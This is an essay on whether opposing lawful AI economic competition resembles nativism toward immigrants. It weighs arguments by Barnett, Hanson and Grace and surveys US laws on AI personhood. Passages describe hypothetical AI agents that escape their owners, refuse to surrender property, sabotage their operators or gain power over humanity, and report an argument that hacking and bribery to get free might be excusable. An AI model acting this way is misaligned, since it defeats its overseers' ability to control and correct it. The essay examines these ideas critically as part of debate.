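# Is Resisting Lawful AI Economic Competition Like Nativism Toward Immigrants?

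## What lawful AI competition would be, and what nativism is

AI systems already write software, answer customers and manage small businesses, and some people who study them expect that AIs will one day earn money, own property and compete with humans on their own behalf. Many find that prospect alarming. A few writers, including the economist Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, reply that this alarm repeats an old hostility toward immigrants, in which an established population fears that capable newcomers will threaten its position and uses the law to keep them out. Critics of the comparison answer that AIs differ from immigrants in ways that matter morally. AIs may want quite different things from us, their makers can copy a trained one for little more than the cost of the hardware that runs it, and their numbers could far exceed those of any past migration.

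Both sides mostly agree about violence. Nobody calls resisting an invasion nativism, and Barnett, who favors the comparison with immigration, puts military occupation in a separate and plainly bad category. The two sides disagree about AIs that obey the law, and lawful AI competition and nativism both need to be defined before anyone can judge that disagreement.

### Three situations that go by one name

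At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. (An agent is an AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn 2026) describes the shop as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage alone. Luna competes with other shopkeepers, but it cannot keep any of the shop's earnings, which belong to the humans and companies behind it. If Luna drove a rival out of business, the rival would have lost to people with a better machine, and would have the same complaint handloom weavers had about power looms.

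So the charge of nativism is a rather poor fit for this first situation, in which firms own the AI products. Nativists also described newcomers as other people's instruments. American labour campaigners said this of contract workers from Europe in the 1880s, and Congress banned the recruiting of such workers in 1885. But those workers had lives and purposes of their own, and it is much less clear that Luna does.

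An AI could instead own property itself. In a debate with Barnett, a researcher in AI control (the study of how to stop AIs from misusing the access people give them) offered an example. Someone publishes a trained model, and someone else launches it as an independent agent with its own resources. The agent starts a software consulting business and invests the profits in AI companies so that it can later buy paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal no human shares. When humans ask it to hand over its property, it refuses. In this case there is a newcomer, with earnings and plans, and a person could be hostile to it.

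The last situation is a whole economy in which agents like that one have done well for a long time and hold most of the wealth and influence. Humans have lost their leading share through trade and law, without force, which writers on AI call peaceful disempowerment. It need not make anyone poorer. If humans own all of an economy worth 100 and later own a tenth of an economy worth 5,000, their share has fallen from 100 percent to 10 percent, but their holdings have risen from 100 to 500. This is a relative loss, and it would be an absolute loss only if they ended up with less than 100. These numbers are an optimistic illustration, and which kind of loss humans should expect depends on wages and on who owns what.

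The comparison with immigrants mainly concerns the self-employed agent and the AI-dominated economy that enough such agents might lead to. Much of today's resistance is about Luna's situation instead. A person who fears losing a job to a company's chatbot may be right or wrong, but calling that fear nativism misidentifies what the person fears.

### What an AI can own today

An AI can own nothing. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe today's AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, and they expect more capable ones to start out the same way, with neither legal rights nor legal duties. If a human and an AI struck a bargain, neither could enforce it in court. The AI also could not sue anyone who took what it had made.

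Lawyers express this by saying that AIs lack legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. A legal person need not be human, since corporations have legal personhood too. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a paper that opposes personhood for AIs, trace the idea to the medieval Church. Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 is usually credited with the *persona ficta*, a fiction that let a monastery hold certain rights although it had no soul. Hoel and Aguirre distinguish natural persons, whose rights come from what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because it makes practical life easier.

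An AI that traded on its own account would need only juristic personhood. People can therefore favour or oppose letting AIs own property whether or not they believe that AIs feel anything. Immigrants, by contrast, are natural persons before any state decides whether to admit them, and a country that refuses them entry does not deny that they can own a house or sign a lease elsewhere.

Four US states have laws that exclude AIs from legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates those of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah to 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Hoel and Aguirre still counted "at least four" such states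 in November 2026.

Many more states have considered the idea. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists a law on AI in schools as one of the only AI rules the state adopted. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system can be considered conscious, but in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected no AI legislation before the December deadline. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel took up the cause in September.

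These laws change little for now, because AIs already had no rights. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) identifies their main effect as removing the ability of judges in a common-law system to recognise an AI as a person in some future case. In a case pending in June 2026, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, argues that Utah's ban breaches the separation of powers.

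The sponsors' reasons vary. Idaho's law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and the public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appealed to the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human. Someone indifferent to AIs could support the Oklahoma sponsor's reason. Claggett's argument depends on what kind of thing an AI is, regardless of what it can do, so it is closer to what the word nativism suggests.

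Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, may go in the other direction. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, who runs the AI firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, propose an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, that an AI agent would run from day to day. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, explains that the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name at the agent's direction, within a trial scheme supervised by the state. The bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an AIC could do anything a company can do, and that the bill seeks to protect the owners from liability for what the AI does.

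An AIC would not be a self-employed AI, because the agent would manage the company's property without owning the company. Each AIC would belong to its one member, a human or a corporation. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that no one had yet introduced the proposal in the state's General Assembly. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the governor on 26 October to ask for documents about it.

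The bans elsewhere may not block such companies. AI Frontiers points out that the four statutes leave open whether a corporation, which is a legal person, may have managers that are not persons. Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent this. An AI could therefore direct a good deal of wealth without owning any.

### Why "lawful" needs a definition

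If an AI is property, it can hardly work for itself without breaking the law, because it would first have to leave its owner's control and so take the owner's property, namely itself. Barnett compares it to an escaped prisoner who intends no harm and only wants to live quietly. The escape was a crime, and any honest work the prisoner does afterwards remains legally doubtful. He also gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who runs away from home, earns a living and hurts no one, but is still breaking the law. If "lawful" meant "permitted to AIs under present law", lawful AI competition would be nearly a contradiction, and anyone could win the argument against it by citing current law.

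The control researcher debating Barnett answered this by judging the act as though a human had done it, and the same standard works here. Lawful competition means gaining income, property or influence only through acts that would be legal if a human did them. The paperclip investor's consulting business is lawful by this standard. Hacking, bribery, interfering with elections and sabotaging the company the AI works for are not.

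The human in the definition has to be an ordinary adult with the right to work and own property, because the law does not treat all humans alike. A migrant without a work permit breaks the rules by taking a dishwashing job that a citizen could legally take. A fair comparison between AIs and immigrants requires setting aside the status of whoever performs an act, and we can do this by asking whether the act would be legal for a citizen.

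The definition leaves some hard cases. An AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers without permission could be described as quitting a job, which any employee may do, or as stealing its employer's most valuable files. The control researcher counts it as law-breaking, but concedes that a standard which condemns acts so close to self-determination "feels kind of messed up". Barnett goes further, arguing that a human adult whom the law treated as property would very likely turn to hacking and bribery to get free, and that few would think worse of them for it. I think both men have a point, and the definition cannot settle which human act the AI's escape most resembles. It works best for an AI that nobody holds against its will, such as one that its owner has released.

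Lawfulness is also a low standard. Much lying, hard bargaining, lobbying and buying up of competitors is legal. The standard applies to each act separately, so something harmless when one person does it stays lawful when a million copies of an AI do it at once.

### What nativism means

The word "nativism" comes from the mid-nineteenth-century United States, where the Know Nothing movement campaigned against Catholic immigrants, most of them Irish and German. The standard history is John Higham's *Strangers in the Land* (1955), which covers 1860 to 1925. Higham defined nativism as intense opposition to a minority inside the country on the ground of its foreign connections, and he traced three strands: anti-Catholicism, fear of foreign radicals, and the belief that Anglo-Saxons were a superior race. His account ends with the Immigration Act of 1924, which set quotas by national origin to favour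 northern and western Europeans.

In *Populist Radical Right Parties in Europe* (2007), the political scientist Cas Mudde described nativism as an ideology which holds that only members of the native group should inhabit a state, and that foreign people and ideas threaten it. His inclusion of ideas is useful here because many people who worry about AIs worry more about what AIs would value than about what they are made of.

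Both accounts describe hostility to newcomers because they are foreign, usually joined to a claim that they threaten the established population. This definition depends on motive, so a tenant who wants less immigration until the city has built more flats, and who would say the same about arrivals from the next province, is not a nativist, even if nativists vote the same way. Nor is a union that objects to employers undercutting wages, provided it objects just as much when the cheaper workers are native. In practice people's motives are mixed, and they often give a respectable reason to hide a less respectable one. Higham himself came to think that historians had relied too heavily on the concept. In a 1958 essay he attributed much of the friction between ethnic groups to ordinary rivalry over status rather than to ideology.

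The comparison with AI depends on why nativism is wrong, which defining it as hostility does not explain. Most of the case against nativism seems to rest on three faults, and a person can commit any one without the others.

The most familiar fault is false belief. In the 1830s, American Protestants bought enormous numbers of copies of a fabricated memoir of life in a Montreal convent, and many were sure that Catholic immigrants would vote as Rome told them to. Evidence can correct this fault, and there is no fault if the belief turns out to be true. Someone who fears AIs has this fault only if they are wrong about what AIs would do.

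Another is partiality without good reason. Most people think parents may favour their own children, and many think a state may favour its own citizens, though some philosophers reply that birthplace is luck and earns nobody anything. Partiality becomes a fault when it rests on a trait that doesn't justify it, as the 1924 quotas rested on ancestry. For AIs the suspect trait is substrate, the material a mind runs on, whether neurons or silicon. Someone who would refuse an AI what they would grant a human with the same character, conduct and inner life owes an explanation of why silicon matters.

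The gravest wrong of nativism is harm to people who have moral claims. In 1939 the United States turned away the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees from Germany, and over 250 of them later died in the Holocaust. Even if an official had applied the quota with accurate beliefs and no ill will, the passengers would have suffered the same wrong. An AI can be wronged in this way only if it has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. If it has none, excluding it from the economy does not wrong the AI, though it might still wrong the human who wanted to hire it.

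## The argument from immigration

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs with goals of their own would have less reason to deceive or attack people if the law let them own property, make contracts and keep what they earned. Buck Shlegeris, the AI control researcher who came up with the paperclip investor, replied in June 2025 that he found it much more plausible than Barnett did that AIs would collude to disempower humanity. Barnett asked what he meant by "disempower humanity" and used immigration to show how broadly the phrase can apply.

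### Immigrants and invaders

Barnett wrote that immigration can be seen as taking power away from natives, because their share of the country's politics, economy and culture shrinks as immigrants become a larger part of the population. But if natives and immigrants trade to the benefit of both, the natives may also be better off than before. Barnett called this a benign form of disempowerment because it harms nobody. An invasion also reduces the natives' influence, but it does so by force and takes away their freedom.

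Suppose a town of 900 people admits 100 newcomers, two of whom are doctors. The natives' share of the vote falls from 100 percent to 90, and the town gets its first clinic in years. If 100 soldiers occupied the town instead, the natives would still be 90 percent of its population, but they would decide nothing. Someone who heard only that the natives had lost influence could not tell which had happened. Barnett found warnings that AIs might disempower humanity ambiguous in the same way.

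He wanted to know which outcome Shlegeris was afraid of. He did not say that people who fear AIs are nativists or, in this passage, that AIs would behave like immigrants.

Shlegeris replied two days later that by disempowerment he mostly meant the violent kind. He imagined AIs that start by sabotaging the company that runs them and end with hard power over humanity, possibly after many deaths. He would not normally call the immigrant case disempowerment, so he used the word more narrowly than Barnett did, and nearly all his concern was about AIs that break laws. Both men set the immigrant case apart from a violent seizure of power, but Shlegeris added that he would still be scared if someone guaranteed that AIs would never break a law. Most of his worry would go away only if they also never lied, which he admitted is more than we ask of humans.

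Shlegeris also thought it plausible that an AI takeover would leave the surviving humans better off on average. Whether a change is peaceful is a separate question from whether people gain from it. Barnett's examples combine the two, since the immigration is peaceful and people gain, while the invasion is violent and they lose. But people could also survive a violent takeover and end up richer, or be ruined by lawful competition.

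A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of brief posts by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, asked Barnett about a case in which AIs lawfully bought up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett answered that this would be bad, and equally bad if humans did it. He thought it unlikely, though, because automation would create so much wealth that supporting everyone would be easy. He expected people to live on dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity, help from family, and jobs in which customers prefer a human. Barnett's argument from immigration depends on this forecast, since he called immigration benign only when natives gain.

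### Barnett's moral case

Five months before the exchange with Shlegeris, Barnett had already argued in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) that humans should be willing to accept peaceful disempowerment. His definition excluded futures in which AIs later turn on people, steal all their wealth, take away all their rights or heat the atmosphere until humans die.

These exclusions make peaceful disempowerment much easier to accept, but they also make it narrower than lawful competition. An AI-run industry could heat the atmosphere substantially without breaking any regulations, particularly if it had helped write them. Barnett would not call that outcome peaceful, but lawful competition could still produce it.

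Barnett borrowed a comparison from a writer named Beren to argue that losing dominance need not hurt. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held almost all the capital and controlled politics, but within a century or two it had become a minor or irrelevant force. Beren had used this history to argue against the idea that humans could live as an aristocracy on top of a productive AI population. Barnett drew a more optimistic lesson from it, because many landowners invested in industry and did well, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

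I think he is right that a class can lose its dominance while many of its members stay comfortable. But the people who displaced the aristocrats were human. They needed the same food, air and protection from theft, so the laws they made for themselves also protected the aristocrats. AIs would not need farmland or breathable air, and laws that suited them might not suit us. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on the essay, pointed out that the aristocrats lost their dominance because other people earned wages, and doubted that AIs would earn much beyond their running costs. If Finnveden is right, AIs may never earn enough to become dominant, and both the hope and the fear that they will are exaggerated.

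Barnett argues, as a moral principle, that we should not discriminate against cognitively sophisticated beings purely because of their substrate. His example is children, whom we let grow up, take on the legal freedoms of adults and use those freedoms to become powerful, even though every new generation reduces the influence of the one before. He asks what moral reason there is to refuse an AI the same freedom if it has the mental capacities that we think entitle a human to it.

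In his essay, Barnett anticipates critics' objection that children mostly grow up to pursue things of value, while AIs might pursue paperclips or the digits of pi, or might have no experiences that matter. He thinks these guesses are probably wrong. He expects advanced AIs to have inner lives and goals as complex and varied as ours. He also expects them to be conscious, because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so probably does something useful, which a machine that perceives and plans in the real world may also need. He leans toward preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how far beings get what they want. On that view, an AI with coherent wishes counts even if it feels no pleasure or pain.

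Few of Barnett's critics need to reject the principle against discriminating by substrate alone. Someone who would restrict AIs because of what they are likely to do is not violating it, and would presumably restrict a human population with the same aims. The disagreement is over Barnett's predictions about what AIs will want and feel, which the principle cannot settle.

In his most striking example, Barnett imagines a proposal to genetically engineer children who would exist entirely to serve their parents. The law would protect them from abuse but give them few other rights, even as adults. If one of them developed a wish that conflicted with service, even one as harmless as collecting paperclips, the owners could replace the person or rewrite the wish by force. Barnett expects most readers to find this horrifying, and thinks that many researchers talk about AIs in much the same way. He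 says the most salient difference between the cases is substrate.

That seems to me a good argument against owning a being with a mind like ours. It is a weaker argument for letting such beings compete with us, because a horrified reader could also conclude that nobody should engineer them. Immigration policy doesn't offer that choice, since a country that turns an immigrant away has no say over whether the immigrant exists.

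Barnett favours giving AIs freedoms and responsibilities gradually because, he writes, they are a new kind of entity and much harder to predict than children, whom humans have raised in vast numbers. He would restrict any AIs that behave dangerously, as the law restricts violent criminals. He grants that controlling AIs is a coherent policy for someone who thinks that any AI with slightly different preferences would try to seize the world, but he objects to limiting AIs merely because they do not share human preferences or serve human interests. An opponent who wants to admit AIs slowly, because nobody yet knows what they will do, could therefore support his policy for years without accepting his philosophy.

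### A change of mind?

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans could lose influence without any AI revolt, suspects that Barnett has talked himself into his optimism. In 2025 Mechanize, a company Barnett co-founded to automate work, published an essay arguing that full automation is inevitable and that speeding it up is desirable. Kulveit called the essay a fine example of the thinking that results "when smart people do evil things" and look for reasons to see themselves as heroes. When another commenter objected that the founders held such views before starting the company, Kulveit cited a 2023 comment by Barnett.

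In the comment, Barnett described the most likely way for AI to end badly. AIs gradually take over the work, and humans retire and hand over the real power, keeping only the titles. The AIs start out wanting almost exactly what their makers want and are content to work for humans, but their values drift until they decide to stop listening, and humanity ends up disempowered or extinct. All this happens without serious deception. Barnett called the outcome "very bad" and said he was not sure what to do about it. Kulveit argued that two years later Barnett was making much the same forecast, but now called the outcome good and wanted it sooner.

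Barnett admitted that his views had changed on a range of questions, but said that Kulveit was inferring too much from one comment. He quoted another of his 2023 remarks, that a peaceful AI takeover "would be good, IMO". He said his mistake in the gloomier comment was using "disempowerment" without distinguishing violent disempowerment, which he considers bad, from a willing transfer of power through law and trade, which he considers probably good or at least neutral.

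The quotation does show that he favoured a peaceful takeover before Mechanize existed, but his reasons for liking the idea have no bearing on whether the comparison with immigration is sound. The scenario from 2023 matters more. Barnett says it is still his best guess about how things could go wrong, and it starts like his benign case, with humans hiring AIs and retiring voluntarily. People in the first decade of such a transition could not tell whether they were in the good version or the bad one. His distinction between peaceful and violent disempowerment is clear in principle, but it depends on how the transition ends, so it doesn't help people who have to decide at the start whether to let AIs in.

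### Hanson's accusation

Barnett's immigration passage makes a comparison without accusing anyone. Two years earlier, Robin Hanson had accused people of "othering" AIs, though he did not mention immigrants. He meant that they marked AIs out as dangerously different and treated them with suspicion for it. His essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* appeared in Quillette in April 2023, soon after ten thousand people had signed a petition for a six-month halt to AI research and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson wrote that most people now say they disapprove of othering humans, or even animals, but that othering AIs was becoming respectable. He blamed this partly on prejudice, since some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly on fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

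In Hanson's account, people who "other" a group unite against it. They refuse to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with its members the way they do with each other, because they expect a fight or see a chance to dominate. Hanson objects mainly on practical grounds. He thinks the last few centuries show that we usually do better by drawing enemies into trade than by trying to control, destroy or isolate them.

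He expects the future to look like "lawful capitalism". Innovation has mostly come in small steps, even in fast periods like the industrial revolution, and for at least a century most change has been peaceful and legal. Large organisations supply most AIs, and they test and monitor these AIs closely because failures embarrass them and they are liable for the damage. With many suppliers competing under the law, AIs will mostly behave as customers want. The worst failures in this scenario resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners, or a military coup, and usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

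Hanson takes some fears of AI seriously. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else, a group that today includes nearly all people. As AIs become more valuable, the first two groups should grow richer relative to the third. If the change were sudden, most people would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He suggests "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs, drawing on a worldwide portfolio of the kinds of assets the second group owns.

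Hanson's charge applies most strongly to objections to a slower change. Even without violence, AIs might come to hold a growing share of wealth because they are more patient or productive than humans, or better protected from theft. They might also profit from doing work that their owners cannot easily check, as human managers sometimes do. Humans could then live comfortably but no longer play the central role in running civilisation. Hanson complains that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their positions fairly, under the same rules that now decide which humans run things.

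In Hanson's main scenario, firms and customers choose the values that AIs act on, so the AIs are much like Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco shop for its owners. Hanson declines to guess when such tools might become conscious agents because he thinks the answer would not much affect his analysis, but it does affect the accusation of prejudice. People can be wrong to distrust a product, but they cannot treat it unjustly, and othering sounds like a serious charge only because its past victims were people.

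The other problem is that earning something fairly does not settle how much power it should bring. Many democracies cap what candidates may spend on an election, however honestly they earned the money. Voters can support the cap because they think the rules for getting rich should not also decide who governs, and they need not think that rich people are dangerous or alien. Someone could want to limit AIs' power for the same reason, without prejudice. Hanson could fairly answer that few of his opponents want only a cap, and that many want AIs kept out of leading positions altogether.

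### The argument in steps

Neither man sets out the whole argument that resisting lawful AI competition resembles nativism. Barnett provides the comparison and Hanson the accusation. Together they come to something like this:

1. Immigrants who compete lawfully reduce natives' share of wealth and influence, but can leave natives better off than before.
2. It is wrong to exclude such immigrants merely because the natives' share would shrink.
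3. AIs that compete lawfully would also reduce humans' share, and could also leave humans better off than before.
4. No further difference between AIs and immigrants affects whether excluding them is wrong.
5. So it is wrong to exclude AIs that compete lawfully, and people who want to exclude them are making the nativist's mistake.

Barnett states the first premise outright, and few people would deny that immigration *can* work this way. Some would deny the second premise. The political philosopher Michael Walzer held in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a political community may, within limits, choose its own members in order to preserve its character. Someone who agrees with Walzer can at least be consistent in resisting both AIs and immigrants on this ground.

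The third premise is a forecast, and "could" makes it look safer than it is, since almost any change could leave people better off. The premise supports the conclusion only if humans are fairly likely to gain, which Barnett believes because he expects automation to create abundance.

But even someone who welcomes immigrants and shares Barnett's forecast can reject the fourth premise, on which the argument depends almost entirely. The premise is that no other difference matters, and since the list of differences is open-ended, a critic needs to find only one that does matter. Critics have proposed several, including alien values, cheap copying, sheer numbers, a possible lack of moral status and Shlegeris's worry about lying. Barnett's arguments from substrate, the growing child and the engineered servant are all meant to show that one difference, the material a mind is made of, doesn't matter.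 For the rest, he relies on predictions about how AIs will turn out.

A difference between AIs and immigrants counts if it takes away one of the reasons why excluding immigrants is wrong, or if it adds a danger that immigrants do not bring. AIs do not eat, for example, but nobody thinks that this alone is a reason to ban them from trading. A lack of moral status would count, because nobody can wrong a machine without moral status the way officials wronged the passengers of the *St. Louis*.

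The accusation at the end of step 5, that people who exclude AIs are making the nativist's mistake, also requires evidence about those people's motives or reasoning. They could be wrong without being nativists, for example if they misjudged how the economy would turn out.

### The restrictionist's fears, moved to AI

Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future, accepts the comparison with immigrants but draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026) she lists what opponents of immigration fear. A country lets in many new agents who do not clearly share its values, and people suspect that a society full of them would be awful. The newcomers' very cheap labour undercuts local wages and leaves locals unemployed. Over time they gain power in the economy, politics and culture until they control everything, and they sideline even the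 locals who first profited from their labour. Meanwhile half the locals may have befriended them and be trying to hand them the country.

Grace writes that the nightmare about foreigners, whether or not it is true of them, is "a good description of the likely AI to come". She thinks AI is worse than the nightmare in three respects. First, foreigners presumably share a lot with us because they are human, but AIs could have radically alien values. She also thinks AIs are likely not conscious, in which case their lives are probably worth nothing. Second, AIs can undercut local workers to an unprecedented degree and will probably be much more competent too. Third, the scale of the influx will be "breathtaking".

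Grace therefore rejects the fourth premise on several grounds, since each difference she names makes AIs harder to welcome than immigrants. Her reversal doesn't require nativists to have been right about anything. The Protestants who thought that Irish voters took orders from Rome were wrong about the Irish, but their mistake is no evidence either way about whether a million copies of one AI would act together.

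Established populations have often drawn up lists much like Grace's about newcomers who turned out to be ordinary neighbours. The ease with which people think of such a list is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, even when the newcomers are AIs. Each item needs its own support, and Grace's list provides little. It also mixes AIs that firms own with AIs that work for themselves. Either kind could bring cheap labour and lost jobs, but an AI that no one controls is more likely to run the country for its own purposes.

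Grace gives more of her reasoning in an earlier post, *Why is the advent of AI a big deal* (April 2026), where she distinguishes cheap thinking from new agents, whom she calls "guys". Until now, the only way to make a new guy who mattered strategically was to have a baby, so the world's supply could not change very fast. One country's supply could change quickly through migration, and she notes that a large influx has historically been "an issue of great concern". With AI, people can create new guys very easily, and nobody knows much about what these guys value. Grace thinks a flood of cheap thinking would be great on its own, and that probably none of the changes she describes would be an extinction risk alone. She worries that they will arrive together, with the new guys controlling most of the new thinking.

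Restrictionists have started to make the same comparison. In *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* (2026), Matt Novak reports on a September debate in Dallas between Joe Allen, an ally of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Allen used the phrase "algorithmic immigrants" five times. To explain his hostility to data centres, he asked why someone would not want a mosque in the neighbourhood, and answered that "the people in there aren't like me" and do not want the same future.

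Allen and Grace both fear AIs, but they differ on immigrants. Allen starts from hostility toward Muslim immigrants and extends it to machines, and if anyone's resistance to AI deserves to be called nativism, his does. Grace takes no position on whether the fears are true of immigrants. The historian Ibram X. Kendi goes further in *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You* (2026), rejecting fears of replacement by people of colour while warning of replacement by unregulated AI. Barnett is relaxed about immigrants and fairly relaxed about AIs. People's views on immigration are a poor guide to their views on AI, which would be surprising if one prejudice explained both.

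## The argument from descendants

Hanson's second reply to people who fear AIs is that AIs come from us, so people who fight them are fighting their own offspring. This argument is separate from the comparison with immigrants, who are strangers from somewhere else. He makes it in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

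### Why Hanson calls AIs descendants

Hanson's post starts with people's wariness of creatures unlike themselves, which turns to fear when the creatures are strange and powerful enough. He grants that this wariness usually serves us well, because we struggle to predict what we don't understand, and animals that side with their own kind often leave more offspring.

The habit has one large exception, our descendants. Our children often differ from us more than our friends do, and our grandchildren may differ more still, but we favour them over almost everyone else. Parents who neglected every child that turned out strange would have few grandchildren, so such parents are rare. In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that evolved creatures are habitually wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

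AIs have no human DNA, so Hanson has to explain how they could be anyone's descendants. He widens the word "gene" to cover whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. On that definition, much of what people pass on is culture. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, took in converts and orphans and had several thousand members by the mid-nineteenth century. Those recruits were the Shakers' descendants in Hanson's sense, because they adopted Shaker beliefs, songs and ways of working. Hanson says in the Quillette essay that culture has outweighed DNA in human evolution for at least ten thousand years, and in the later post he says many hundreds of thousands. The two estimates differ widely, but his argument requires only that culture outweighs DNA now.

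AIs get their culture from us too. People want AIs that can share their world, Hanson writes, so they are giving them human traits such as laughter, friendship, markets, law and democracy, and AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that an instinct to fight them for being strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". How far AIs' values would really resemble ours is a separate dispute, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up with Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*

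Hanson concedes that hardly any of our ancestors could do anything for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and that until recently nobody could favour descendants without DNA. Natural selection therefore never gave us a general habit of favouring distant descendants, and Hanson claims only that it would have with more practice. The "mistake" is a failure to follow an instinct that humans don't have. Nobody can check what instincts a different evolutionary past would have given us, and they might have included caution. A commenter on the post pointed out that humans also evolved to fear predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that AIs might turn out more like those than like loving great-great-grandchildren.

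Some people will answer that they care about what is right, not what evolution favours. Hanson replies that few moral thinkers would defend acting on a raw fear of others whose only crime is that they might one day be different. That is a fair point against raw fear, but it would apply equally to visiting aliens, so it doesn't depend on kinship. Kinship matters only in the evolutionary half of the argument, and what selection favours is a poor guide to what anyone should do, since it can favour a man who leaves one family to start another.

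### The people who may not leave Earth

Hanson compares his opponents to someone who wants to ban space travel. This person argues that Earth is stronger than space today, but space is much bigger, so its people would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. The safe course is therefore to let nobody leave. Hanson replies that this person has taken a side too early. Backing your own side might make sense once Earth people and space people both exist, but until someone leaves, the future people of space are as much our descendants as the future people of Earth.

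Suppose a hundred families live on Earth. Earth has room for three grandchildren per family, and space has room for thirty more per family. No family knows which of its grandchildren would leave. The ban stops people in space from outnumbering each family's three grandchildren on Earth, but it leaves each family with thirty fewer grandchildren, so every family is worse off if descendants are what count.

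The example works because each family can expect some of its own grandchildren to live in space. Hanson admits in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be poorly suited to space. I think nearly everybody is in that position with AI. Unless people learn to copy their own minds into machines, none of the hundred families will have a grandchild who is an AI. Each will have human grandchildren who must compete with AIs, along with a small share in the culture that the AIs inherit. A family could reasonably prefer to protect its grandchildren.

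Space settlers would also leave Earth, so they would not compete for its land, electricity or customers, whereas AIs would. Hanson compares outer space with "mind-space", the range of possible minds, into which he expects AIs to expand. But any mind has to run on something physical, and for now AIs run in data centres on Earth.

### Mind children before and after Hanson

The phrase "mind children" comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who used it as the title of his 1988 book. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that he was less alarmed than many people by the prospect of machines taking over, because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". He advised giving these machines every advantage and bowing out once humans had nothing more to contribute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit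 the earth, but that they would be our children. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) writes that Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil spread a dream of technology freeing the mind from the body, and that their successors still do.

Hanson asks only that humans not fight their mind children, whereas Moravec wanted humans to make way for them. Moravec's position is an early form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to take over humanity's leading place.

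Google co-founder Larry Page seems to hold a similar view, though the evidence is second-hand. During an argument about AI at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk repeated the story in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that it would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

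The story helped Musk's case, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, had already written in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page used the word, so there is better evidence for the insult than for the remark about extinction. Page seldom speaks in public, and what is known of his views comes mainly from other people's memories.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk also compared AI to a "very smart child", whom nobody can control once it has grown up but whom its parents can teach to be honest and good. Page's insult, "speciesist", suggests prejudice against another species, which is an odd accusation if humans relate to AI as parents to a child.

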